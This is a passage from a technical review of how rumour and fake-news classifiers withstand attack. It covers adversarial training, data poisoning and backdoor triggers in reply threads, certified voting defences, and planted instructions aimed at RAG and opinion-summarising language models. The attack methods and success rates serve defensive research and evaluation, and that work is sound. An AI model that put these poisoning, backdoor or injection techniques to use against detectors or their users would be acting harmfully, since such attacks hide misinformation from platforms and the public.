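| BERT, PHEME 2018 | 83.4% | 41.2% | 43.1% | 44.2% |
| HAT4RD, Weibo | 94.8% | 85.3% | 72.6% | 69.6% |
| BERT, Weibo | 90.7% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 47.4% |

HAT4RD held up best against the attack most similar to its training and worst against PWWS, which replaces words with synonyms. Under PWWS, its accuracy on both PHEME sets fell below the 66% and 63% a classifier would get by always predicting "non-rumour". A real attacker has to change the text itself, and a synonym can move a word's vector much further than the small disturbances used in training.

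The comparison also can't separate the effect of adversarial training from that of the network. HAT4RD processes posts one at a time before combining them, which may itself improve robustness, and the attack results don't include the same network with ordinary training. Ni and colleagues didn't add any replies, so their results apply only to reworded threads.

### Training on one attack

The hardened RoBERTa model in the 2024 CheckThat! competition is a rare case in which outsiders attacked a finished defence. Przybyła and colleagues trained it for one pass over the data, ran BERT-ATTACK on the training texts, then trained it for another pass on the original texts and the altered ones that had fooled it. The competing teams received the model a week before the deadline.

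In the propaganda task, which uses news sentences with and without propaganda, the training seems to have worked well against BERT-ATTACK. That attack changed 70% of verdicts for the unhardened BERT and 32% for RoBERTa. But BeamAttack changed 99% for BERT and 97% for RoBERTa, though it needed an average of 10,287 queries per text for RoBERTa, compared with 4,097 for BERT.

The earlier comparison of attacks showed little protection on rumour threads, even against BERT-ATTACK. These comparisons are only approximate, because RoBERTa and BERT also differ in their original training. Still, a team that tested its hardened propaganda classifier with BERT-ATTACK alone would have thought it had solved more than half of the problem.

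### CogniDir: training on the most damaging kind of comment

Tong and colleagues released CogniDir in October 2025 and revised it in 2026. It classifies a news item as fake or real from its text and comments, and it trains on three kinds of misleading comment. Their example is an accurate report that a city has no new cases of a respiratory illness:

- A comment that distorts facts claims that a hospital recorded 47 new cases.
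- A comment that confuses the logic argues that the figures must be false because officials still recommend masks.
- A comment that applies emotional pressure says that a friend at the hospital knows of hidden deaths, and tells readers to protect their families.

Three language models (Mistral-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen-32B) generated the comments. Two annotators checked 540 of them and accepted 90.6% as relevant, natural and consistent with their type.

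**The vulnerability score.** After each pass over the training data, CogniDir tests the detector on three validation sets, one for each kind of comment. For kind $j$, let $a_j$ be the detector's accuracy and let $q_j$ be the typical probability it gives to the correct label (the geometric mean). The score is

$$s_j = -a_j\log q_j-(1-a_j)\log(1-q_j)$$

It is high when the detector is often wrong, and higher still when its confidence doesn't match its accuracy. The next pass then gives each kind of comment a share of

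$$p_j=\frac{s_j+1}{\sum_k (s_k+1)}$$

The table shows a worked example of one reallocation. The accuracies are those Tong and colleagues report for the start of training, and the values of $q$ are invented.

| | Distorted facts | Confused logic | Emotional pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, $a$ | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Typical probability of the correct label, $q$ | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Vulnerability score, $s$ | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
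| Share of the next round | 30.8% | 34.0% | 35.2% |
| Comments out of 60 | 19 | 20 | 21 |
| Comments out of 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Emotional comments do the most damage and get the largest share, but the shift is small because adding 1 to every score makes the shares more equal. CogniDir uses only six comments per item, so after rounding, this example still gives two of each kind. To move the split to one, two and three, with the other scores unchanged, $q$ for emotional comments would have to fall to just under 0.1, which means the detector would be giving wrong answers with almost complete confidence.

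This makes one of the paper's results hard to explain. When Tong and colleagues replaced the formula for the shares with a softmax, another common formula, F1 fell by an average of 11.1 percentage points. F1 is the F-score used earlier, here averaged over the fake and real classes. Yet with the scores in the table, a standard softmax would also give two comments of each kind. The actual scores may have been much further apart, but a team should compare the rule with an equal split before adopting it.

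The next table gives F1 under attack for CogniDir, for its closest rival on each dataset after hardening, and for dEFEND, the older attention-based detector that MALCOM also attacked.

| Dataset | Detector | Original comments | Attacked | Attacked, after hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo16 | dEFEND | 0.902 | 0.727 | 0.745 |
| Weibo16 | GenFEND | 0.915 | 0.578 | 0.867 |
| Weibo16 | CogniDir | 0.955 | 0.792 | 0.945 |
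| Weibo20 | ARG | 0.812 | 0.576 | 0.803 |
| Weibo20 | CogniDir | 0.936 | 0.728 | 0.947 |
| RumourEval-19 | L-Defense | 0.610 | 0.343 | 0.709 |
| RumourEval-19 | CogniDir | 0.822 | 0.552 | 0.812 |

The paper reports a fall of more than 18% for an earlier detector, dEFEND, whose F1 on Weibo16 dropped by 17.5 points, or 19% of its original value. Several other detectors lost far more. After hardening, the largest reported gain is 17.9%, the difference between CogniDir and ARG on Weibo20. This figure is also relative, and equals 14.4 percentage points. The gains on Weibo16 and RumourEval-19 were 9.0% and 14.5%.

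Those gains measure CogniDir's lead over its rivals, and much of that lead existed before hardening. On all three datasets, the closest rival gained more from hardening than CogniDir did. On Weibo20, ARG gained 22.7 points and CogniDir 21.9. These results suggest that training on hostile comments helps many detectors, whether or not they use the reallocation rule. They don't prove that CogniDir's training is worse, because a higher starting score leaves less room to improve.

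Before GenFEND was hardened, the attacks turned 47.9% of its correct "fake" verdicts on Weibo16 into "real" and 36.4% of its correct "real" verdicts into "fake". They also misled Qwen2.5-32B, a language model that judged the items without any extra training. Its F1 on Weibo16 fell from 0.831 to 0.282, or from 0.805 to 0.495 when the team removed the randomness from its answers. This is much stronger evidence of danger to language models than the earlier tests with Mistral-7B and ChatGPT, which were poor detectors even before the attacks.

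With the original comments, CogniDir scored 0.955, 0.936 and 0.822, ahead of every rival. But Tong and colleagues don't say whether they measured this before or after hardening. If it was before, the paper gives no figure for how hardening affects scores when there is no attack. On Weibo20, the hardened detector scored 0.011 higher under attack than the detector did on the original comments. That would be odd if both figures came from the same hardened model, but the difference is only about one standard deviation between runs, so it could also be chance.

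The hostile comments in the test come from the same three language models, with the same instructions, as those in training. Tong and colleagues say they have not yet thoroughly tested the detector on comments from unseen generators or on real hostile comments. When Qwen-32B alone wrote both the training and the test comments, F1 under attack on RumourEval-19 rose to 0.924, above the 0.822 for the original comments. The researchers suspect that the detector had partly learned to recognise Qwen's style. A higher score under attack suggests that the detector is using the hostile comments as clues to the right answer.

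Mixing three generators removed this anomaly on RumourEval-19, but that result doesn't show how well the detector would handle a fourth. A simple check is to train with two of the generators and test with the third, rotating through all three. A more independent test would use real comments copied from other stories, because a detector can't recognise those by a generator's style. Koren and colleagues fooled detectors with a single copied comment. The test sets should also be larger, since RumourEval-19 has only 55 test items, 16 of them fake.

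### When the training data are poisoned

Adversarial training assumes that the labels are right and that the team added any hostile posts in the data. Poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in the training data, can break both assumptions. The risk grows if a detector keeps learning from new posts, as a platform might want to keep up with attackers. *Adversarial Data Poisoning for Fake News Detection* (Siciliano, Maiano and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker could make such a detector misjudge a chosen news item without changing the item, by feeding the detector other examples to learn from. The paper's first experiments used logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, and found that its vulnerability varied with the model's complexity and the type of attack.

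A backdoor is harder to notice because the classifier behaves normally until a trigger pattern appears. *Backdoor Attack on Propagation-based Rumor Detectors* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2025) tested such an attack on reply trees. The trigger was a set of added posts whose vectors resembled those of the posts they answered. The attacker added the trigger to some training threads and changed those threads' labels to the desired one, but left all existing posts unchanged.

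The team altered 5% of the training threads that did not already have the attacker's chosen label. Given the dataset sizes, that is about 25 of 654 training threads in Twitter16, 45 of 1,192 in Twitter15 and 96 of 5,140 in PHEME, or between 2% and 4% of all the training data. The table shows how often the trigger then made the classifier give test threads the attacker's label.

| Detector | Twitter16 | Twitter15 | PHEME |
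|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolution | 100% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Graph attention | 68.3% | 86.1% | 99.5% |
| GraphSAGE | 97.0% | 95.6% | 100% |
| Bi-GCN | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| EBGCN, which also estimates how reliable each link is | 99.6% | 100% | 99.5% |

The attacker's target label was "non-rumour" on Twitter16 and PHEME but "false rumour" on Twitter15, so the Twitter15 results show that an attacker can control the verdict but not that they can hide a rumour. Jin and colleagues think the attention network resisted the attack better because it gives little weight to posts at the edge of the tree, where the trigger sits.

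Ordinary testing would probably miss the backdoor, because accuracy on clean threads fell by at most 3.5 points and in a few cases rose. The attacker also didn't need to know the detector's design. Attacks planned on a simpler surrogate model still succeeded at least 96% of the time against Bi-GCN and 82% against EBGCN.

Genuine replies offset the hostile ones in an evasion attack, but they don't help against poisoning. In a poisoned training thread, the genuine posts outnumber the trigger posts by ten to one and mostly point to the true label, but the thread carries a different label. The classifier can fit such threads only by learning to let the trigger override everything else.

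Limiting each post's influence also makes this kind of backdoor harder to learn. Suppose a network averages post scores that have no lower limit, and a poisoned thread has 20 genuine posts scoring 0.8 and two trigger posts. To bring the average below 0.5, each trigger post must score less than −2.5, and training pushes the network towards such values. If scores were limited to between 0 and 1, the two trigger posts could lower the average only to 0.73.

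The attack's success depended almost entirely on the content of the added posts. When Jin and colleagues gave these posts the vectors of ordinary posts from the same thread, the attack succeeded less than 2% of the time. When they instead placed the added posts at random, it still succeeded at least 95% of the time.

In the test threads, the trigger was 20% of the original thread's size, or about 50 posts in an average Twitter16 thread and six in an average PHEME one. The experiment therefore doesn't show that two or three posts can defeat any number of honest ones. If the number of trigger posts were fixed, a plain average would dilute them as the thread grew, while a classifier that takes a maximum might not. A tester can check this by keeping the trigger the same and adding genuine replies.

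The attack also creates only vectors for the trigger posts, not real text, and the team leaves writing sensible sentences with the same effect to future work. The attacker has to change labels too, which an ordinary user can't do directly. Someone who prepares or shares a dataset can, and automatic labelling may let outsiders influence labels through the posts they write.

A simple first step in looking for a backdoor is to check a random sample of training labels. With 25 altered threads among 654, a sample of 60 has about a 90% chance of including at least one. For the PHEME figures, the same chance requires a sample of about 120. The reviewer still has to recognise the altered thread, which is difficult in data where many labels are wrong by accident. *MADE* (2024) covers graph classifiers in general and tries to remove the trigger's effect after poisoning. Jin and colleagues leave defence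 against their own attack to future work, so a team that uses a general method should plant a harmless test trigger and check that the method removes it.

### Signs of false confidence

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) re-tested seven popular defences for graph networks with attacks designed against each one. Most gave little or no improvement over an undefended network, and some did worse. The attacks changed links between documents instead of adding replies, and the seven defences didn't include adversarial training. But Mujkanovic and colleagues also found that almost everyone tests defences with attacks that ignore the defence, and this flaw is common in work on threads as well, including the work on SINCon.

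Their method also applies to threads. The tester first reuses attacks that worked on similar classifiers, then tries a simple search that keeps whichever change helps most, and then builds an attack around the defence. If the defence removes posts that look out of place, the tester should limit the attack to posts that pass the filter. If training added a penalty, the attack's objective should include it. Attacks that learn from repeated attempts, such as XARELLO, should be trained on the hardened classifier. Even if all these attacks fail, another might succeed, so a guarantee requires a certificate.

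CogniDir's result with Qwen-32B shows how much using one generator for all the hostile posts can inflate a classifier's score. Using several generators is better, but the test still needs posts from at least one source not used in training.

Nobody reports how accurate a hardened classifier is on unattacked threads. Evaluations should give this accuracy separately for rumours and non-rumours, because a classifier that labels every thread a rumour would pass any test that counts only the rumours an attack causes it to miss.

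| Study | Source of the test attack | Did a new attack target the hardened model? | Clean accuracy after hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Same generator as in training | No | 0.4 to 0.9 points lower |
| Ni and colleagues | Three standard attacks, one close to the training method | Yes | 92.5% to 94.8% |
| Przybyła and colleagues (RoBERTa) | Six outside teams | Yes | Not reported |
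| Tong and colleagues | Same three generators as in training | No | Unclear |

The two studies in which new attacks targeted the hardened model are also the two in which large weaknesses remained.

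## Combining posts so that a few cannot decide

Adversarial training prepares a classifier for the hostile replies that its designers can generate. Designers can also limit how much any single post affects the classification, whatever the post contains. The drawback is that any such limit applies equally to a genuine reply that settles the question.

### Simple limits and what they cost

The table shows how several limits affect the earlier thread of 20 posts that each score 0.8, with a threshold of 0.5. Hostile replies score 0, or the lowest value a cap allows. With no limits, it takes 13 hostile replies to bring a plain average below the threshold.

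| Limit | Hostile replies needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-odds, each post capped at 1% and 99% | 7 | Small |
| Sum of log-odds, each post capped at 20% and 80% | 21 | Strong evidence counts no more than weak evidence |
| Mean without the highest and lowest fifth of scores | 15 | Rare but telling replies drop out |
| Median | 20 | Rare but telling replies have almost no effect |
| Attention, at most twice an equal share per post | 5 | A decisive reply counts at most double |
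| One vote per account, if 12 accounts wrote the 20 posts | 8, from 8 accounts | Fewer genuine votes |
| Merging of identical replies, if 8 of the 20 are the same | 8, all worded differently | People who independently agree count once |

Tight caps protect a sum well, but they erase differences in the strength of evidence. Ben's report that he is standing on the bridge might score 0.02, which is nearly three times as much evidence against the rumour as a vague doubt scoring 0.2. With caps at 0.2 and 0.8, both posts count as 0.2.

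Trimmed means and medians can also ignore the few posts that reveal a rumour. This matters more in threads than in most data because so few replies deny or question a claim. Suppose four posts score 1 and sixteen score 0.5. The average is 0.6, but the median is 0.5, and so is the mean after removing the highest and lowest fifth of the scores. With a threshold of 0.55, a detector that uses the average catches this rumour, while one that uses the median or trimmed mean misses it even without an attack.

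In the example, a cap on attention raises the number of hostile replies an attacker needs from one to five. But the cap limits only the final weights, not how the earlier layers of a network like PLAN mix posts. Zhang and colleagues try to even out influence throughout the network with SINCon, though training can encourage this but not guarantee it.

The classifier gives each account one vote by averaging the account's posts before it averages across accounts. One person then can't gain extra weight by posting 13 replies from the same account. This doesn't raise the earlier cost estimates, which already assume a new account for every reply, and it helps the attacker when genuine users post several times each. Merging duplicates would undo the attack that repeated one comment five times, but not an attack that used reworded copies. A milder rule could weight a group of identical replies by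 the square root of their number, so that 100 copies count as ten.

A classifier limited to 512 tokens can read only about 12 posts, and five early hostile replies can flip its decision. Sampling posts at random from the whole thread makes this less likely. If the classifier draws 12 posts from 200 genuine ones and the five hostile replies, the chance of drawing all five is about one in 3.6 million. With only 20 genuine posts, it is 1.5%. The draw has to be unpredictable, and since one sample may miss the most informative replies, the platform should classify several samples and combine the results.

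### Robust aggregation inside a graph network

A graph network combines vectors at every post in every layer, so a hostile reply can distort many averages besides the last one. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann, in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, replaced the weighted mean in each layer with an estimator they call the Soft Medoid. The medoid of a set of vectors is the member with the smallest total distance to the others. Choosing only that member discards a lot of information, so the Soft Medoid instead takes a weighted average that favours central vectors:

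$$s_i=\frac{e^{-D_i/T}}{\sum_q e^{-D_q/T}},\qquad D_i=\sum_j\lVert x_j-x_i\rVert$$

Here $s_i$ is the weight of vector $x_i$, and $D_i$ is its total distance to the other vectors. The temperature $T$ controls how much more weight central vectors get. A very low $T$ selects the medoid, and a very high $T$ gives a plain average.

The same formula works on single scores. With 20 genuine posts at 0.8 and 13 hostile ones at 0, each genuine post has a total distance of 10.4 to the other posts, and each hostile one has 16. At a temperature of 1, a hostile post gets $e^{-5.6}$, or 0.4%, of a genuine post's weight, so the result is 0.80, compared with 0.48 for the plain average. The verdict changes only at the twentieth hostile reply, as with the median. The Soft Medoid has a breakdown point of one half at any fixed temperature.

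Geisler and colleagues tested it on Cora ML, a collection of linked documents. The last column gives the average number of added links that provably could not change a correct classification.

| Aggregation | Accuracy | Added links withstood |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary graph convolution | 82.3% | 0.25 |
| Median of each coordinate | 80.1% | 0.41 |
| Medoid | 72.4% | 0.73 |
| Soft Medoid, temperature 1 | 82.3% | 0.66 |
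| Soft Medoid, temperature 0.5 | 79.5% | 0.79 |
| Soft Medoid, temperature 0.2 | 77.0% | 0.89 |

The lowest temperature more than triples the guarantee, but it is still less than one link on average. On Citeseer, the guarantee rose from 0.16 to 0.89 links, and accuracy fell by less than one point.

The robust versions in the table also used graph diffusion, which first adds weighted links between nearby documents that are not directly linked. Geisler and colleagues suspect that an estimator with only a few inputs can't separate genuine ones from outliers, and that a few adversarial links soon form a majority. This is a serious obstacle in reply trees, where most replies have no answers and are linked only to the post above them. Aggregation at such a reply combines only two vectors, its own and its parent's, and the median of two vectors is their average. Robust aggregation is more likely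 to help where many posts meet, at a popular source post and in the final average over the thread. Robust aggregation also made the network less robust to changes in the documents' content, which in a thread would mean reworded posts.

*Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* introduced the Soft Median, a successor that needs less computation because it weights each neighbour by its distance from the median instead of comparing every pair. It too loses much of its robustness without diffusion. To attack it, Mujkanovic and colleagues had to modify its distance calculation during the search, because the gradient is otherwise zero for some of the links an attacker might add. A tester who skips this step could mistake a faulty attack for evidence that the classifier is robust.

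*Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested several defences against an attacker with full knowledge of each one. The table gives accuracy on the attacked Cora ML documents. The budget is the number of links the attacker could change, as a share of the document's original links.

| Budget | Graph convolution | Soft Median | RUNG | Network that ignores links |
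|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 80.0% | 84.0% | 72.6% |
| 50% | 12.0% | 62.7% | 72.7% | 72.6% |
| 100% | 2.7% | 46.7% | 70.7% | 72.6% |
| 200% | 0.0% | 8.7% | 69.3% | 72.6% |

Hou and colleagues explain that under the Soft Median each outlier still pulls the result a little, and these pulls add up. Their method, RUNG, gives a link no weight once the vectors at its two ends differ by more than a set amount. RUNG worked far better under heavy attack, but no better than ignoring the links altogether.

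RUNG's rule could also do harm in a thread. It suits documents that mostly link to others of the same class, and most of the experiments used such data. Ben's denial is useful because it contradicts the source post, so a rule that drops replies unlike the post they answer might discard it. Neither this study nor the one on the Soft Medoid tested reply trees.

### A vote that four accounts cannot change

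A robust aggregator limits the distortion of a vector, but later layers may still turn a small distortion into a different verdict. A certificate has to cover the whole classifier. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, found a simple way to do this for poisoned training data, and Li and Wang (2025), in *AGNNCert*, use a similar method for graphs that an attacker changes after training. It can be adapted to threads as follows:

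1. Use a fixed rule, such as a hash function, to turn the ID of each replying account into a group number from 1 to 15.
2. For each group, classify the source post together with that group's replies.
3. Return the verdict that most groups support.

If 12 groups vote "rumour" and three vote "non-rumour", four hostile accounts cannot change the verdict by adding replies, no matter how many they post or what they write.

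The rule assigns each account to a group using only that account's ID, so all of a hostile account's replies enter one group, and its arrival doesn't move anyone else to a different group. Four hostile accounts can therefore alter at most four groups. The other 11 or more receive the same input as before, so a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input returns the same votes for them. In the worst case, all four altered groups switch from "rumour" to "non-rumour", which makes the result 8 to 7. The verdict is still "rumour", but a fifth hostile account could reverse it by making the result 7 to 8.

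More generally, if the winning verdict has $a$ votes and the other has $b$, then $k$ hostile accounts can't change the result as long as

$$a-k>b+k,\quad\text{or}\quad k<\frac{a-b}{2}$$

In the example, $k$ must be less than 4.5.

Five accounts succeed only if they enter five different groups that voted "rumour" and change the vote in each one. If the attacker can't predict the groups, five accounts land in five different such groups 12.5% of the time. An attacker who keeps adding accounts until five such groups each contain one needs about eight accounts on average. A secret key in the hash function keeps the groups unpredictable, though the guarantee against four accounts holds even if the attacker knows the grouping rule.

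This protection doesn't depend on the content of the replies. If a language model follows an instruction hidden in one reply, the attacker gains only one of the 15 votes.

But the guarantee covers few accounts. Five new accounts cost about $0.50 at the lowest price used earlier, and even a unanimous vote of 15 groups is guaranteed to withstand only seven. The middle cost estimate for a verdict at 200 replies included 76 hostile accounts. A guarantee against that many would require at least 153 groups, all in agreement, with little more than one reply each.

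### Where the proof stops

Every group contains the source post, so rewording that post can change all 15 votes. The certificate gives no protection against this rewording, and the post's author is often the attacker. Li and Wang's own rule for classifying whole graphs assigns each node to a single group. Using that rule on a reply tree would limit the source post to one vote, but the classifier would have to classify the other groups without seeing the claim that the replies discuss.

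A separate certificate could cover small changes to the source post's wording. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) adapts a random-deletion method to certify text classifiers against a limited number of insertions, deletions and substitutions. This method is less suitable for added replies, because every word of a hostile reply would count as an insertion.

Splitting a thread also leaves little evidence in each group. If ten accounts each post one reply, about half of the 15 groups receive no replies, and the classifier has only the source post to use for them. With fifty replies, each group receives 3.3 on average, but if four of the fifty (8%) are denials, at least 11 groups contain no denials. A vote over groups can therefore overlook rare evidence, much as a median does.

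The way a team prepares the data can also invalidate the proof. If the classifier uses the total number of replies, or keeps only the latest 24 before splitting them into groups, a hostile reply in one group can alter the input to others. The team also has to remove links between replies in different groups. If the classifier is a language model that samples its answers, its votes may change even when the input doesn't.

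The guarantee also does not cover genuine users' reactions to hostile replies, since it applies only to the original thread with those replies added. If one hostile reply provokes ten genuine users into answering, their posts enter other groups and may change more votes.

The proof doesn't show that the original verdict is correct, and Li and Wang warn that a poisoned classifier may produce weaker guarantees. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) extends the voting method to training graphs by splitting them too and training a separate classifier on each group. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) covers altered labels and links when a network classifies individual nodes.

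Certificates against poisoning need a lot of training data. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the classification of at least half of the test images. For handwritten digits, the guarantee held against more than 500 inserted training images, but for CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs, it held against only nine. The backdoor attack on Twitter16 altered about 25 of 654 training threads. If each altered thread affected only one classifier, a guarantee against 25 would require at least 51 classifiers. Each would be trained on about 13 threads, and classifiers trained on so little data would seldom agree.

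### Certificates on other data

No published study seems to have tested a certificate on rumour threads. The closest experiments use graphs of other kinds.

Li and Wang classified graphs from four collections of molecules and proteins. The collections averaged 16 to 284 nodes per graph, which is similar to many threads. About 60% of the graphs were correctly classified and certified against ten changes, and some were certified against 25. An added node counts as one change however many links it has. Ordinary accuracy stayed close to an undefended network's in most cases, but fell from 71% to 65% in one collection. A certified accuracy of 60% is less impressive than it sounds, because all four collections have only two classes. A classifier that always gave the more common label would be right at least half the time, and no attack could change its answer.

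Computing time is roughly proportional to the number of groups. On the collection where accuracy fell most, testing took 86 seconds instead of 2.7. Li and Wang also found that certificates improved when they trained the network on the small groups as well as on whole graphs. A team that splits threads should do the same, since a classifier trained only on long threads may misclassify a group of only three replies.

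**Random removal.** A classifier can also label many small random samples of a thread and take the majority label. *PointGuard* (2021) does this for 3D point clouds. If an attacker adds only a few points, most samples contain none of them, so the majority label should stay the same.

For a thread, suppose that each of 50 accounts has posted one reply, and that the classifier votes "rumour" on 90% of all possible samples of five replies, with the source post included each time. After $m$ hostile replies, the share of samples that contain none of them is

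$$\binom{50}{5}\bigg/\binom{50+m}{5}$$

With five hostile replies in the thread, 61% of the samples contain none of them, and 90% of those samples vote "rumour". That gives at least 55% of all votes, so the hostile replies cannot change the verdict. With six, the guaranteed share drops just below half. If each sample had 12 replies instead of five and agreement stayed at 90%, the guarantee would cover only two hostile replies. Larger samples usually make individual votes more accurate, so a designer has to balance accuracy against the guarantee.

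A long thread has too many possible samples to classify them all, so the platform has to estimate the 90% from a random selection. The certificate then holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99%. The platform should also sample accounts instead of posts, because otherwise one account could use up the whole budget with five replies.

*Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) randomly removes both nodes and links from a graph. Removing links alone works poorly against added nodes. If an attacker adds ten nodes with five links each, and every link has a 90% chance of removal, all 50 links are removed only 0.5% of the time. Removing a node also removes all its links, so if each node has a 90% chance of removal, all ten are removed 35% of the time.

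When an attacker could add at most ten nodes with up to five links each, this method correctly classified and certified 72.9% of all test documents on Cora ML and 66.6% on Citeseer. An earlier method that removed only links certified none. Without an attack, the new method's accuracy on Cora ML was 73.5%, compared with 80.9% for the earlier one. Lai and colleagues classify individual documents, which keep their own text even when their neighbours are removed. Classifying a thread depends on many posts, so heavy removal might harm it more.

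Any certificate for threads also has to beat a classifier that ignores replies. In the study by Wan and colleagues, BERT reached 87.2% accuracy on PHEME from source posts alone. Because it reads no replies, all of that accuracy is certified against any number of added replies.

### Language models that read groups of posts

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. The system, RobustRAG, divides the passages into groups, gets a separate answer from each group, and combines the answers in a way that limits the effect of each one. The tests focus on small numbers of malicious passages, such as one in ten. On a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, and 38% were certified. An ordinary system answered 69% correctly,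 with none certified. Correct answers that aren't certified can still survive an attack, and RobustRAG cut the success rate of two known attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

Thread verdicts are easier to combine than free text if the model must choose from fixed labels. *SMSR* (2026) describes how a vote that counts identical written answers can fail. Honest answers split the vote because their wording varies, so a few hostile answers that repeat the same sentence can win.

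Other defences rely on agreement among the genuine texts. *RAGSentinel* (2026) gives conditions for separating poisoned documents from genuine ones, including that most of the documents are genuine and that the genuine ones resemble one another. Genuine replies in a thread often do not resemble one another, because they include jokes, questions and denials.

Even a very good filter may not be enough. The 2026 study *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* tested a model that summarises many people's opinions, some of which contain planted instructions. The summary failed to follow the majority 57.9% of the time. A filter that removed 99.3% of the hostile inputs lowered the failure rate only to 47.7%. It fell to 20.2% when the researchers also trained the model to list each person's stance and work out the majority before writing. A thread classifier could go further by having a model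 label each reply separately and ordinary software count the labels, so that an instruction in one reply couldn't change how the others are counted.

### What to do with an uncertain verdict

A platform can send doubtful threads to human reviewers instead of acting automatically on every verdict. It can start with threads that are spreading fastest and whose verdicts the fewest hostile accounts could flip. Reviewers should also see threads where the classifier calls the source post alone a rumour but changes its verdict when the replies are included, because a person can check whether the replies are a genuine correction or an attack.

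Attackers can also target the review queue. If replies affect a thread's rank, hostile accounts can push harmless threads to the top and a real rumour too far down to be reviewed. A platform whose reviewers can check 200 threads a day could choose 100 using only the source post and its reach, and the other 100 using the replies as well. Hostile replies could then crowd out threads only in the second 100.

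The platform can also postpone a verdict until enough independent accounts have replied. An attacker can supply the required number of accounts within a minute, so the count could exclude accounts that registered together or regularly appear in the same threads. Excluding all new accounts would be simpler, but it would also exclude a witness who joined to report the event.

With a vote over groups, the platform could instead act only on verdicts certified against, say, four hostile accounts. The 12-to-3 thread qualifies, but one hostile account could delay the decision by changing the vote to 11 to 4, which is certified against only three. Delaying a verdict therefore takes far fewer accounts than reversing it. Since most threads never attract many replies, the platform also needs a deadline, after which it relies on the source post or asks a reviewer.

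### Figures for a robustness report

A report on a thread classifier should contain at least these figures:

- Accuracy without an attack, separately for rumours and non-rumours, with the replies and from the source post alone.
- The number of hostile accounts and replies needed to hide a detected rumour, and the number needed to get an accurate report flagged. The report should give the median and the most vulnerable tenth of threads, for several thread lengths.
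- The success rate of a single hostile reply, and of the same number of ordinary replies as a control.
- The attacker's knowledge, number of queries and estimated cost per success, and whether the attack targeted the final version of the classifier.
- The share of altered or added posts that still serve the attacker's purpose when people read them.
- Certified accuracy against one, two and four hostile accounts, with the confidence level and a statement of whether the source post may change.
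- The share of genuine replies that filters, merging or trimming remove.
- The share of threads that go to reviewers or remain undecided, with and without an attack, and how long each wrong verdict lasts.
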